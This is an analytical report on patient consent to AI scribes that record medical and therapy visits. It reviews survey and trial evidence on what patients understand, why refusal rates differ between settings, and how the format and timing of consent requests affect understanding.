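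Ghanouni and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each question, so that readers can look at the points they consider important. They also doubt that informed choice is all-or-nothing, and compare it to justice, which people value without expecting a score for it. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, examined 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on how to define or measure informed choice.

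### Why a fall in agreement proves nothing by itself

Counting how many people still agree takes less effort than testing their understanding, but it isn't a reliable way to judge a consent rule. If agreement falls after a clinic brings in a longer form or a wait, it doesn't follow that the new step made people think, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a clinic asks 1,000 patients for permission to record, and that 600 would agree and 400 would refuse if they knew everything relevant. When the clinic makes only a short request, 820 agree, made up of those 600 and 220 who would refuse if they knew more. The clinic could add one of two steps. One informs everybody perfectly. The other teaches nobody anything but is tiresome enough to put off 27% of the 820, at random.

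| | Agreements | Recorded, but would refuse if informed | Not recorded, but would agree if informed | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 820 | 220 | 0 | 220 |
| Step that informs | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step that only deters | about 599 | about 161 | about 162 | about 323 |

A clinic that counted only signatures could not tell the two steps apart, but the first removes every wrong outcome, while the second leaves more of them than the short request did. The tiresome step puts off 59 of the 220 people who were agreeing by mistake, but also 162 of the 600 who wanted to agree. Random deterrence makes things worse whenever more people want to agree than agree by mistake. If most agreements were mistakes, even a pure nuisance would reduce wrong outcomes, but it would not improve anyone's understanding.

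An unwanted recording may be worse than a missed one, because a patient who declines today can accept at the next visit, while a recording may be hard to take back. Someone who thinks it is at least 2.7 times as bad could use these numbers to defend the tiresome step. But that would be a case for recording fewer people, and its supporters should say so rather than claim that the step helps patients understand.

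Real consent steps probably both inform patients and change who agrees. A written notice may inform the patients who read it and put off those who can't face another form, and the second group is unlikely to be a random 27%. Comprehension scores can separate these effects only if researchers test everyone the clinic asked, including those who refused. If a tiresome form mostly drives away people who find the subject confusing, the average score among those who agree will be higher even if they learned nothing from it.

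The measure of informed choice has a similar weakness. The 220 patients who agree by mistake may well have a positive attitude to the scribe because nobody has told them what would put them off. Their attitude would then match their decision, so only the knowledge questions could reveal the problem.

### Five questions about AI recording

A clinic can't ask a patient with a cough 39 questions. Five would cover the points that differ most between AI tools and might reasonably change a patient's decision to consent.

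| What the person should know | Open question | Mistake to listen for |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the audio | Who gets the recording, apart from your doctor? | It stays on the doctor's phone |
| Retention | How long will the company keep the recording and the transcript? | Both disappear after the appointment |
| Secondary use | What else can the company do with what you say? | Nothing, because it removes the names |
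| Right to refuse | What happens if you say no? | The doctor will not see me |
| Effect of withdrawal | If you change your mind next month, what happens to today's recording and note? | Everything disappears |

The last question requires an inference as well as a fact. A tester should ask all five as open questions first and offer multiple-choice answers, including "I don't know", only to people who get stuck. It makes sense to report each answer separately, since someone who gets four of the five right but believes they would lose the appointment if they refused has not made a free decision.

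The correct answers differ between clinics, so each clinic has to work them out from its own vendor's terms. If those terms are unclear, staff may struggle to do this and could mark a patient's correct answer wrong.

A client may also answer wrongly because the therapist never disclosed the information, which is likely under the brief notices that Illinois and Colorado allow. Testers therefore need a record of what the therapist disclosed, so they don't mistake a gap in the notice for a failure to understand.

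## What do people understand and choose when asked today?

Researchers have asked thousands of patients whether they like AI scribes and whether they would agree to one. Almost no studies seem to have tested whether those patients know who receives the audio or how long a company keeps it. Most of the evidence on understanding therefore comes from people's ratings of their own knowledge, with some clues from the choices they make. Such ratings matched test scores poorly among the cancer patients in Boston.

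Most people say they know little about the use of AI in healthcare. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. Only 16% said that a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, and 46% were not sure. About one in five of that 16% thought they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it. In 2026, 9% of Americans aged 50 and over told AARP, an organisation for older people, that a provider had ever explained the use of AI in their care. For *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) gave a questionnaire to 55 patients in the waiting room of a fracture clinic near London. Six said they understood ambient AI "very well", while 28 answered "not really" or "not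 at all".

Some of these people have probably never come across an AI scribe and had no reason to learn about one. Still, 72% of respondents in the Pew survey said that a provider who uses AI to take notes should tell them. In the University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare*, a November 2025 survey of 3,000 US adults, only 14% to 16% said they needed neither notice nor a request for permission.

### Two descriptions of the same tool

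The most direct evidence on the effect of an explanation comes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. For *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (2025), Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues contacted 34 clinicians who had tried out a scribe, and 18 agreed to take part. The researchers observed and interviewed these clinicians, mostly primary care doctors, watching them introduce the tool and ask for spoken consent before the interviews.

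They recruited patients separately, through the commercial research app Dscout, to protect the privacy of the people in the consulting rooms. The 103 participants were NYU Langone patients who reported that a doctor had already used such a tool with them. Each received $30 for a 60-minute survey that included hypothetical questions and questions about their own visits.

After a brief description of the scribe, 84 of the 103 patients (81.6%) agreed to its use. After an expanded description, which covered the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement, 57 (55.3%) agreed, about a third fewer. The same patients apparently responded to both descriptions, since both percentages are out of 103.

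The 27 may have learned something that mattered to them, or a longer and more worrying text may have put them off. As with the invented clinic, we cannot tell which from the number of agreements.

In the same survey, 61 of the 103 patients did not want their data shared with the company that supplies the scribe. Since 84 agreed after the brief description, at least 42 must have agreed despite not wanting their data shared this way (84 + 61 − 103 = 42). The company normally receives the audio, so at least half of those who agreed to the short request were agreeing to data sharing they said they did not want.

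Many of them may not have known it. Others may have taken "shared" to mean that the company could use the data for its own purposes, or may have disliked the sharing but thought it a fair exchange for a more attentive doctor. Some people probably did accept sharing they disliked, because at least 15 of those who objected to it still agreed after the expanded description, which mentioned the company's involvement.

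Patients were nearly unanimous about what they wanted to know. In deciding whether to consent, 101 of them considered it important or very important to know who has access to the recording, and 99 said the same about how the audio is used and about where it goes. Eighty wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity during a recorded visit carried legal risks. Many also wanted a clear way to opt out and asked whether they could withdraw later. Patients can easily call any information important, so the 27 lost agreements are better evidence than these ratings that the details matter.

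The study has several limits. More than four in five participants had a college degree or postgraduate education, the average age was 37, and all could complete a long survey in English. People who read less easily might have benefited less from the expanded description or found it more alarming. Refusing is also easier on an app than with a doctor waiting and an appointment at stake.

The expanded description changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell whether the AI features, the storage or the company's role put people off. If patients saw the brief version first, they may have taken the second, more detailed request as a hint to reconsider. Most importantly, nobody tested what patients understood after either version. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causes. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of consent wording for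 AI scribes since.

### What patients expect before they meet a scribe

Before introducing an AI scribe, UC Davis Health emailed a survey to 9,171 of its primary care patients in early 2024, and 1,893 completed it (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025, *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*). The email described a tool, similar to a cell phone, that listens to the conversation and creates notes, which the physician reviews. It did not mention a vendor or storage. Of the respondents, 48% expected the tool to have a good effect on their visits, 33% were neutral and 19% expected a bad effect.

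The Californians wrote most often about mistakes. Of 1,330 comments, 39% were about the accuracy of the notes, 15% about privacy and security, and 13% about the recording itself. In New York, by contrast, almost everyone called questions about the data important. The way of asking probably explains much of the difference. The New Yorkers rated topics that the researchers had chosen, while the Californians wrote whatever occurred to them after reading a description that did not mention a company, which gave them little reason to ask about a vendor.

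Forty-three percent of the Californians wanted the clinic to tell them when they made the appointment, 32% when they reached the examination room and 15% when they arrived at the clinic. More wanted a conversation (57%) than an email (45%), though they could choose both. Some of the New York clinicians wanted to ask patients just before starting the recording, and others wanted someone else to ask at check-in. Lawrence and colleagues propose informing patients before the visit and confirming consent in the room.

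At the British fracture clinic, 36 of 54 patients wanted to be asked for consent at every visit or more often. Only six chose a single consent for all future visits, which is roughly what Colorado's therapy law allows. Thirteen preferred not to be told about the tool at all. At least eight of the 36 didn't say they wanted to be notified, which suggests that some of them hadn't thought much about the subject before the questionnaire.

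The UC Davis figures may not represent the clinics' patients well. Only a fifth of the patients replied, and 87% of those who did were over 50, compared with about 45% of the clinics' patients. Respondents aged 18 to 30 were more sceptical, with 31% expecting a bad effect, but there were only 64 of them.

In the New York study, 81.6% of patients consented after receiving basic information, but only 55.3% of the same patients consented after a fuller description. Leiserowitz and colleagues cite only the first figure in support of their own results. They conclude that most patients would accept a scribe if clinics introduced it with appropriate education and asked permission first. But the New York study gives little support to the idea that explaining more will persuade more patients to consent.

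### Hardly anyone refuses in the clinic

Lawrence and colleagues found from health systems' public documents that clinicians usually ask for spoken consent at the visit. In practice, refusals are rare. Kaiser Permanente reports that 7,260 physicians in northern California used an AI scribe in 2,576,627 visits between October 2023 and December 2024. Lawrence and colleagues, citing the programme's published evaluation, give a refusal rate below 0.5% under standard notification procedures such as signs or a spoken explanation.

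In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a pilot in palliative care, two trainee doctors obtained consent from all 21 patients with whom they wanted to use the tool. Twenty-one patients are too few to show much about how often people refuse. Even if 13% of all such patients would refuse, a group of 21 would all consent about one time in twenty.

Some patients who accept an AI scribe would rather not have one. Among 118 patients who answered a Kaiser survey after visits with the tool, two-thirds were comfortable with it, 26% were neutral and 8% felt some discomfort. At Stanford, clinicians had to notify everyone in the room and patients could decline. Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,202 patients there after a visit with a scribe (*Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*). They found that 73.6% wanted the provider to use it again and 18.9% did not.

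| Patients | What they responded to | Share refusing or reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, about 2.6 million visits | Notice in the clinic | Below 0.5% refused |
| Kaiser, 118 after a visit | Question about comfort | 8% uncomfortable |
| Stanford, 2,202 after a visit | Question about using it next time | 18.9% would not want it |
| UC Davis, 1,893 before the rollout | Short description by email | 19% expected a bad effect |
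| British fracture clinic, 54 | Question about opting in | 24.1% unlikely to opt in |
| New York, 103 on an app | Brief description | 18.4% did not agree |
| New York, the same 103 | Expanded description | 44.7% did not agree |

The figures from Stanford, UC Davis and the brief New York description are similar partly by chance, since the questions differed and none of the samples represents patients in general. Still, the true share of reluctant patients is probably much higher than Kaiser's refusal rate.

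### Why the survey and the clinic disagree

In New York, 18.4% of patients did not agree to the scribe after a brief description, and 44.7% did not agree after an expanded one. At Kaiser, fewer than 0.5% refused. The extra detail could account for about 26 points of the 44-point gap between Kaiser and the New York patients given the expanded description, but something else must account for the other 18.

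The patients differed, since one group were Kaiser members in northern California and the other were New Yorkers who answer surveys on an app. But all 103 New Yorkers had reported a previous visit with a scribe, and NYU Langone's policy is that clinicians obtain spoken consent at the start of each such visit. If they remembered correctly, many of the 19 who rejected the brief description had probably agreed to much the same request from their own doctor.

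Patients may have misremembered whether their visits involved an AI scribe. One who reported such a visit wrote, "I would never see a doctor who uses this." Either the report was wrong or the patient had already seen a doctor who used one.

Clinicians also influence the refusal rate by choosing whom to ask. Some in New York relied on a "gut feeling" to spot patients who would not like the tool. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto. One usually did not mention the scribe at a very sensitive appointment if it would be the patient's first time with it. Patients who are not asked cannot refuse, so a clinic's count of refusals will miss the people most likely to object. But this selection cannot fully explain the refusal rate. Of 102 Kaiser physicians who answered a survey, 63% used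 the scribe at every in-person visit, and the reluctant patients at Stanford had all had a visit where the tool was used.

The way a clinic asks probably matters too. If it relies on a sign or an announcement, a patient who does nothing is treated as agreeing, and one who objects must interrupt the doctor. On an app, agreeing and refusing take the same effort. None of these studies compared the two arrangements with the same patients, so they don't show how many of the remaining 18 points come from this difference.

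The Stanford survey did not include a question about the reluctant patients' reasons, so it is also unclear what they were thinking when the recording began. Some may have had a mild preference against it and decided not to object. Others may have felt unable to object, or disliked the scribe only after reading the note. The difference matters for consent rules. If the preference was mild, little has gone wrong, but a patient who kept quiet out of fear has not consented freely, however well they understood.

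### When the person asking does not know

Patients learn about a recording mainly from the professional who wants to make it, and many professionals lack the facts. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), Kaiser therapists say, as they had told LAist, that their consent conversations leave out where recordings are stored and who has access. Two social workers' accounts help to explain the omission. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland who sits on a union bargaining committee, said that when she asked managers about privacy safeguards, they assured her that the tool was compliant and told her that checking it was not her job. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker in southern California, said Kaiser had also refused her requests for an explanation.

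Kaiser told the reporters that it stores recordings for no longer than 14 days, does not use the data to train AI models, and records nobody without their knowledge and consent. These therapists had apparently not been told about the 14-day limit. The Markup relies on a handful of people, some of them in negotiations with their employer, which is too few to show how common the problem is across Kaiser.

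The studies of doctors suggest the same, however. Many of the clinicians in New York were unsure how the vendor stored or secured the data. One became uncomfortable after learning that the vendor would keep it for up to a year and study transcripts to improve the product. In Toronto, where many doctors had picked a scribe themselves, one recalled questions about storage and access that they did not feel confident answering. The same doctor needed two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute consultation to explain the tool to a new patient.

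Even an institution that has studied the subject can give conflicting answers about how long it keeps recordings. Gary Leiserowitz, who led the UC Davis survey, told TechTarget's *What patients want to know about AI ambient scribing* that the recording is deleted within 10 days, but the health system's page for patients gives about 30 days. One figure may be out of date. A patient who remembered either figure correctly could still fail a test based on the other.

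When clinicians explain the scribe, they often describe its benefits. According to Marcucci-Morris, Kaiser's patients frequently hear that it will reduce burnout and give doctors more time with their families, so declining feels like making the doctor's job harder. The model notice from CHCANYS, the New York association of health centres, compares the tool to "having another person in the room scribing your visit" and says providers can focus more on the patient. The comparison helps people picture what the tool does, but a human scribe typing notes does not make an audio file that goes to an outside company.

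Pacheco has also encountered the app as a patient at Kaiser. Her doctor told her that it would be used but did not ask for permission. Pacheco knew far more about the tool than most patients do, but she still needed a moment to think before she refused. The doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable afterwards, and Pacheco later changed doctors.

### What people keep to themselves

Patients who do not want to refuse can agree and say less. In the New York survey, 35.0% of patients said they would censor themselves when talking about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illicit activity. By the same calculation as before, at least 34 of the people who agreed to the scribe after the brief description would have held something back about illicit activity, though a clinic's records would show them all as consenting.

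The survey does not clearly show that a recording inhibits people more in a conversation about depression than in a check-up. For a routine physical examination, 63.1% of the patients expected no change in their behaviour, so the other 36.9% expected some change or gave no clear answer. That is slightly more than the share who would censor themselves about mental health, although the questions may have offered different answer options. The higher figures for sexual health and illicit activity are more convincing.

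Patients at the British fracture clinic were less worried. Sixteen of 54 thought they would be less open about their concerns if AI were used during the appointment, and 24 disagreed. This may be because patients with a fracture have little they want to keep private from an orthopaedic surgeon.

In Toronto, 7 of the 17 doctors described patients who seemed to hold back. Some patients agreed to the scribe and later asked the doctor to turn it off. One of them, discussing a very sensitive matter, did not want it recorded even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor believed the patient objected to somebody else forming an opinion of him. If so, he understood the arrangement well enough and disliked it, and a better explanation of storage and deletion would not have changed his mind.

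Evidence from therapy clients is more limited. College-aged counselling clients interviewed for *I Don't Trust AI* (2026) were open to AI for scheduling and basic note-taking but wanted it kept out of the therapeutic conversation, and they expected counsellors to obtain informed consent. An AI scribe has to listen to that conversation to write the notes, so it is unclear whether they would accept one. One online post analysed in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) came from a person who had declined to sign a consent form for recorded therapy because it made them uncomfortable.

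One of the Toronto doctors, however, said that patients with mental health problems felt *more* heard with a scribe, because the doctor was no longer typing while they talked. A recording might therefore make some people say more and others say less. All of this evidence is based on what patients predict they would do and what doctors think they noticed. None of these researchers compared what patients disclosed with and without a recording.

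The figures also may not hold outside medicine. Half of the New York patients would have been guarded about illicit activity in front of a doctor, who can often treat them without hearing about it. A defence lawyer usually needs to know about it, and a client who agrees to a recording and then leaves out the worst part may get bad advice. Legal privilege might reassure some clients, but only if they know it exists and believe it covers a transcript on a company's server. A parent talking to a child-protection worker has even more reason to be guarded, since the worker may have to pass on what the parent says.

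## Does the format of the request change what people understand?

Most patients learn little about an AI scribe before they agree to it, so clinics and lawmakers have reason to look for better ways to ask. Researchers have tried to improve consent to medical research and operations by shortening forms, making videos, lengthening conversations and quizzing people on what they had just heard. Understanding was poor to begin with. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of trial participants and found that understanding had not improved in 30 years. About three-quarters understood that they could leave at any time and two-thirds understood confidentiality, but only 52% understood that chance decided which treatment they got.

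In 2004, Flory and Emanuel reviewed 42 trials of ways to improve consent. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* (Colombo, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2021) summarises their results. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) updated the 2004 review but included only randomised trials, covering 54 interventions. Both reviews dealt with consent to research. *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (Glaser, Nouri and colleagues, 2020) covered 60 interventions for patients facing operations and other procedures. The table shows how many interventions of each type produced a statistically significant gain on a test of understanding.

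| Change to the usual process | Flory and Emanuel, 2004 | Nishimura and colleagues, 2013 | Glaser and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler, redesigned or extra written material | 6 of 15 | 9 of 22 | 6 of 14 |
| Video and other media | 3 of 12 | 5 of 16 | 15 of 27 |
| Interactive digital tools | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | 11 of 13 |
| Longer discussion | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 | Not counted separately |
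| Teach-back, or a test with feedback | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These counts are rough, because a small trial can easily miss a real gain. The first two columns also overlap. The last row drops from five of five to one of three mostly because Nishimura and colleagues excluded trials without random assignment. One of those trials had retested only people who made mistakes on the first quiz, so their scores were almost certain to rise.

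The size of the gains is harder to establish, since most research teams wrote their own tests. To combine results from different tests, reviewers divide the difference between two groups by the spread of their scores, which gives a "standardised" difference. Kinnersley, Phillips and colleagues used this method in Cochrane's *Interventions to promote informed consent* (2013), a review of 65 trials with 9,021 patients facing operations and other invasive procedures. Up to a day after the improved consent process, the standardised difference in knowledge was 0.53, which means the average patient in the improved group scored higher than about 70% of the comparison group.

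The difference was 0.68 between one and 14 days later and 0.78 after that. The advantage lasted, but the increase probably doesn't mean patients learned more over time, because different trials contributed to each figure and both groups were presumably forgetting. The reviewers could not tell which kind of intervention worked best. Only one of the 65 trials tried to measure informed consent as a whole, and its design was weak.

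### Shorter and simpler forms

Nishimura and colleagues reported their largest pooled effect, 1.73, for improved consent forms. Taken at face value, this means the average reader of an improved form would outscore about 96% of those who read the ordinary one. But across the 21 comparisons for which the review lists average scores, the median gain was only three percentage points. In one real trial with 207 cancer patients, for example, a simplified form raised the average from 69% to 72%.

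Most of the pooled trials were simulations, in which people read a form for a study they were not going to join. The effect was 2.23 in those trials and 0.57 in the three where people faced a real decision, and the uncertainty range for those three included no effect. The effect was also larger when people went through the forms alone (2.6) than when a member of the research team sat with both groups (0.33). Having someone there to answer questions may make up for many of the flaws in a bad form.

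Shortening a consent form does not seem to improve understanding by itself. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* reports a study within START, an international HIV trial, that randomly assigned 77 sites to each type of form. Among 4,229 participants, 80.2% of those given the concise form understood the purpose of randomisation, against 82% of those given the standard form. Neither this difference nor the difference in total comprehension scores was significant. The concise form's advantage was that it gave people less to read without significantly reducing their understanding, which is a good reason to use it.

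### Two versions of a sterilisation form

Wording can matter a great deal when people have only the form to explain what they are agreeing to. In the United States, women insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, must sign a standard federal form 30 days before a sterilisation. The form requires a ninth-grade reading level, according to NEJM Clinician, and researchers have drafted a version at a sixth-grade level.

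Zite and Wallace (2011), in *Use of a low-literacy informed consent form to improve women's understanding*, compared a standard consent form with a simpler one at a teaching clinic in the south-eastern United States. They randomly gave 99 women the standard form and 102 the simpler one, with no extra counselling. The women were aged 21 to 45, and a research assistant measured their reading skills and asked them questions about sterilisation.

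Women with the simpler form were more likely to know each of four facts. The gap was 33.7 percentage points for when the signed form would expire, 23.6 points for the required wait between signing and the operation, 15.7 points for the fact that sterilisation is permanent, and 8.2 points for the fact that equally effective, non-permanent methods exist. When the researchers showed the women both versions, 94% preferred the simpler one.

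The two largest gains were in understanding the paperwork. Permanence and alternatives matter much more to the decision, but the gains there were smaller, perhaps because more women already knew about them. The researchers recruited women by age, so many may have had no plans to be sterilised, which makes the trial closer to a simulation than to a real decision. In practice a doctor would also talk to the patient, which would probably shrink the simpler form's advantage. Still, a 15-point difference in understanding whether an operation can be undone is large for a change of wording.

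A web-based guide improved pregnant Medicaid patients' knowledge by a similar amount in *A Decision Aid to Support Tubal Sterilization Decision-Making Among Pregnant Women*. Their scores averaged 20.8 percentage points higher than with usual care alone, and the improvement appeared at every level of education.

The therapy laws in Illinois and Colorado require written notice but set no reading level, so they would accept a notice written like either version of the form in the sterilisation trial. Both versions were in writing, so the trial did not test the one detail of format that these laws regulate.

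### Video and interactive tools

After the 2004 review, Emanuel told a trade publication that for videos "there's no evidence it's going to work" (*Study needed on consent process*). Later evidence is more favourable but still mixed. In *Enhancing Informed Consent*, Jamal, Samnani and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies of video or computer-based consent and found that it roughly doubled the odds of good knowledge, although results varied widely between studies.

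A large trial published two months later, *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from adding a video to the consent text. It included 1,535 people considering a real study of obesity and heart disease at Duke University. Everyone got an 11-page online text, and three of the four groups also got a video of about 13.5 minutes, presented by a doctor, by an actor playing a patient, or as an animation. The share who passed, by answering at least five of seven questions correctly, was 87.3% with text alone and between 83.9% and 87.2% with a video.

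Scores were so high that a video could have raised them only slightly. The researchers tested only people who had agreed to join, so the results don't show what the roughly 650 others understood.

Videos may do more for memory than for immediate understanding. Nishimura and colleagues describe two trials, one with pregnant women and one with people who inject drugs, in which a video made no significant difference on the day but helped people remember more later.

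Interactive tools have a better record. In the studies that Glaser and colleagues reviewed, 11 of 13 computer, tablet or phone programs that patients had to work through improved understanding. The small trial closest to AI tested a computer character that talked people through a consent document. People who used it understood about as much as those who had a human guide, and among people with adequate health literacy, both groups did better than those who read alone. Only 18 people were in the comparison between the computer and the human, too few to show that the two are equally good.

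### Talking, and checking what got through

Longer conversations improve understanding on average, but the size of the improvement is unclear, because the review by Nishimura and colleagues gives the pooled effect as 0.53 in its abstract and 1.03 in its results. Two of the trials suggest that who holds the conversation matters. Cancer patients whom an oncology nurse phoned for an additional conversation scored 83% on average, compared with 66% for those who weren't called. Patients with HIV who had an additional conversation with the doctor enrolling them scored 63% on average, compared with 60% for those who didn't. The nurse may have had more time, or patients may have found it easier to admit confusion to someone who wasn't recruiting them, but two trials are too few to tell.

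Teach-back lets the professional find mistakes in what the person has understood. In two of the three trials that Glaser and colleagues counted, patients went through the usual consent process and then explained the key points back to the doctor. In the third, patients took a knowledge test, got a corrected copy and then went over it with a nurse by phone. Understanding improved in all three. When digital tools are included, all eight interventions that combined interaction with a test or teach-back worked, compared with 23 of 43 that involved no interaction.

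People often need their misunderstandings corrected. Even with a simplified consent procedure, only about 40% of participants in *Clinical Research in Low-Literacy Populations* could correctly explain all eight key points at the first attempt. In *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients*, staff repeated the teaching and testing until people had everything right. This took two rounds or fewer for 80% of people, and 98% eventually succeeded.

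That result is impressive but partly a product of the method, because people who hear the same questions several times can learn the answers without understanding them. Flory and Emanuel had the same worry about quizzes with feedback. In one old trial, elderly volunteers who could repeat a quiz up to three times averaged 89%, against 69% for those who could not, and some of that gain must come from practice. The evidence is also weak, as Glaser and colleagues judged none of their 52 studies to be at low risk of bias. A fairer test would ask new questions, preferably ones that require people to apply what they have learned.

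Teach-back also lengthened the consent conversation, by 2.3 and 2.6 minutes in two of the trials and by 21 minutes in the third.

### Writing, speech and separate documents

Illinois and Colorado require written notice, but the trials give little reason to use writing instead of speech and some reason to use both. In the studies that Glaser and colleagues reviewed, written material improved understanding in six of ten cases when patients got it in addition to the usual process, and in none of four when it replaced part of that process. Those four cases are few, and some of the trials only swapped one form for another, so they don't show that speech works better than writing.

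Written information may have an advantage later. Among the trials in Nishimura and colleagues' review that tested people both immediately and later, improved forms and multimedia helped people remember, while longer discussions and quizzes did not significantly do so. A client who agreed to recordings in January and wonders in June whether the company still has them can check a written notice but can't replay a conversation. This is a good argument for the written notice in the therapy laws, if the client keeps a copy and it contains the answer.

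Both laws also exclude consent that sits among unrelated terms. Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing a separate consent document for recording with a clause in a general form. The nearest evidence comes from online sign-ups. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network, and 74% chose a quick sign-up that skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. The researchers had planted outrageous conditions in the terms of service, including one that claimed the user's first-born child as payment, and 98% of people missed them.

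This finding supports the ban on burying consent in general terms, since a clause about AI on page four of an intake form would probably go unread too. But the privacy policy in the experiment was a separate document, and most people still skipped it. A separate page is more likely to get attention in a therapist's office, where it may be only a few lines long and the therapist is present, though a client can still sign it without reading it.

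### What the forms leave out

People can't learn from a notice what it leaves out, whatever its format. Consent documents for research involving AI often omit basic information. In *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined documents from 114 trials and found no information in 58% of them on what type of AI the trial used or what it was for. The public registry, which few participants read, often had more detail about the AI than the document they signed.

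All 114 documents gave people the right to withdraw, but 45% did not mention what would happen to their data afterwards, and only four offered a choice about this. About a third did not mention where the data would be stored. Only 16 were both short enough to read in about ten minutes and written below a college reading level.

Most of these trials used AI for tasks such as diagnosis or predicting risk, so they don't show what patients are told about AI scribes. The researchers worked from documents in a public registry, so they may have missed explanations staff gave in person, and they did not test anyone's understanding. But ethics committees review research consent forms and usually don't review a clinic's notice about its note-taking software, so there is little reason to expect the clinic's notice to be more complete.

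### Letting a language model rewrite the form

Language models are good at simplifying difficult text, and researchers have started to use them on consent forms. In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi (2025) had the open model Mistral 8x22B write the opening summary of the consent form for four studies, based on their research protocols. Eight evaluators compared these with human-written summaries. The model's summaries scored 90.6% for understandability, against 67.2% for the human ones, at about the same reading level.

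The design of the comparison favoured the model, because its instructions drew on the same 18-point checklist that the evaluators used for scoring, while the human authors had presumably never aimed at that checklist. The model's perfect score for "actionability" was based on a single item, whether the summary explained how to give consent. The evaluators were also co-authors of the paper, and no patients took part.

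The check for errors was fairly weak. Two evaluators rated each summary for accuracy and completeness, and ratings for the model's summaries and the human-written ones did not differ significantly. With so few ratings, this doesn't show the summaries were equally accurate. Neither version got full marks on risks.

The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 summarised consent forms for cancer trials. More than 80% of readers reported that they understood the trial better, though this is a self-rating, not a test result. The errors appeared when the model went beyond the source text. A model asked to explain a scribe vendor's terms might similarly give a plausible retention period that is not in the contract, and neither the patient nor the clinician would notice.

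The more careful approach is to have someone who knows the subject compare each new version with the original. For *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, a plain-language expert rewrote four sections of a cancer-trial form by hand, and two oncologists confirmed that the new text was accurate and complete. A clinic could do the same with a model's draft, but the checker would need to know the vendor's contract as well as the medicine.

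### From a long form to a short request

Simpler consent forms improved understanding by replacing long, difficult documents. A doctor who asks "Is it all right if I record this for my notes?" is already using short, plain wording, but the question doesn't explain what happens to the audio. The trials of shorter forms are therefore of little use here, though they do give a reason not to supply that information in a five-page document.

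Nishimura and colleagues found that improved consent formats hardly ever reduced the number of people who joined a study, yet the New York patients were much less willing to accept an AI scribe after a fuller description. Part of the explanation is that most of the format trials gave people much the same facts more clearly, while the New York description added facts. The one trial in which Nishimura and colleagues found lower enrolment required doctors to follow a total disclosure procedure, which raised understanding scores from 62% to 74%. A 1998 review, also summarised by Colombo and colleagues, found that giving people more information and more time tended to lower the consent rate. Some patients will probably say no when clinics add the missing facts.

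Other methods transfer better to consent for AI recording. A clinician can ask one teach-back question, such as "Who gets this recording, apart from me?", and correct the answer before switching anything on. This should take less than the two or three minutes that teach-back added before operations, where there was more to explain, but it adds to the time some doctors already spend introducing the scribe. Handing out a short written sheet as well takes almost no time, and the patient can look at it later.

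Patients in a clinic don't pay the same attention to a consent request as research volunteers do. The volunteers often had a staff member whose job was to explain the study, while a patient with chest pain has other things to think about. The trials also relied on staff who knew the right answers, and clinicians who use an AI scribe may not know them.

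## Does asking earlier help?

Patients have little attention to spare during an appointment, so asking for their consent beforehand may help. Where the law requires no waiting period, a clinic can send the request days ahead, hand it over at check-in, or have the doctor ask just before the recording starts.

Asking days ahead gives people time to read, look up the vendor, talk to a relative and refuse without a doctor watching. Hardly anyone refuses in the clinic, and more people might refuse from home. But people forget, and they may not connect a message they read on Monday evening with the phone on the doctor's desk on Tuesday. When the doctor asks just before recording, the patient can see the phone and knows roughly what the conversation will cover, but has a few seconds to decide while the doctor waits. Asking at check-in may give a patient ten minutes to read, although the receptionist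 probably knows even less about the vendor than the doctor does.

Early notice also removes surprise, which can change people's answers without teaching them anything. Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *From Discovery to Decisions*, interviewed 19 Android users about how they decide whether an app may use their location, camera or microphone. A friend's recommendation could build enough trust to override their hesitation when the app later asked for permission. The researchers also cite a study in which people were about twice as likely to deny a permission they did not expect. A clinic that messages patients about recording the day before might therefore get fewer refusals at the appointment simply because the question does not surprise them.

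### Operations and medical research

Surgeons and medical researchers can also ask for a signature either at an earlier visit or on the morning of the operation. People who decide on the day seem to understand more than critics expect. *Coerced consent in clinical research*, a protocol for a randomised trial, reviews earlier work on patients invited to join anaesthesia trials on the day of surgery. The vast majority understood the trial's purpose and knew that taking part was voluntary and that they could withdraw. They could take in the form and decide in half an hour or less. But these findings don't show whether an extra week would have helped, and half an hour is far longer than people spend deciding about an AI scribe.

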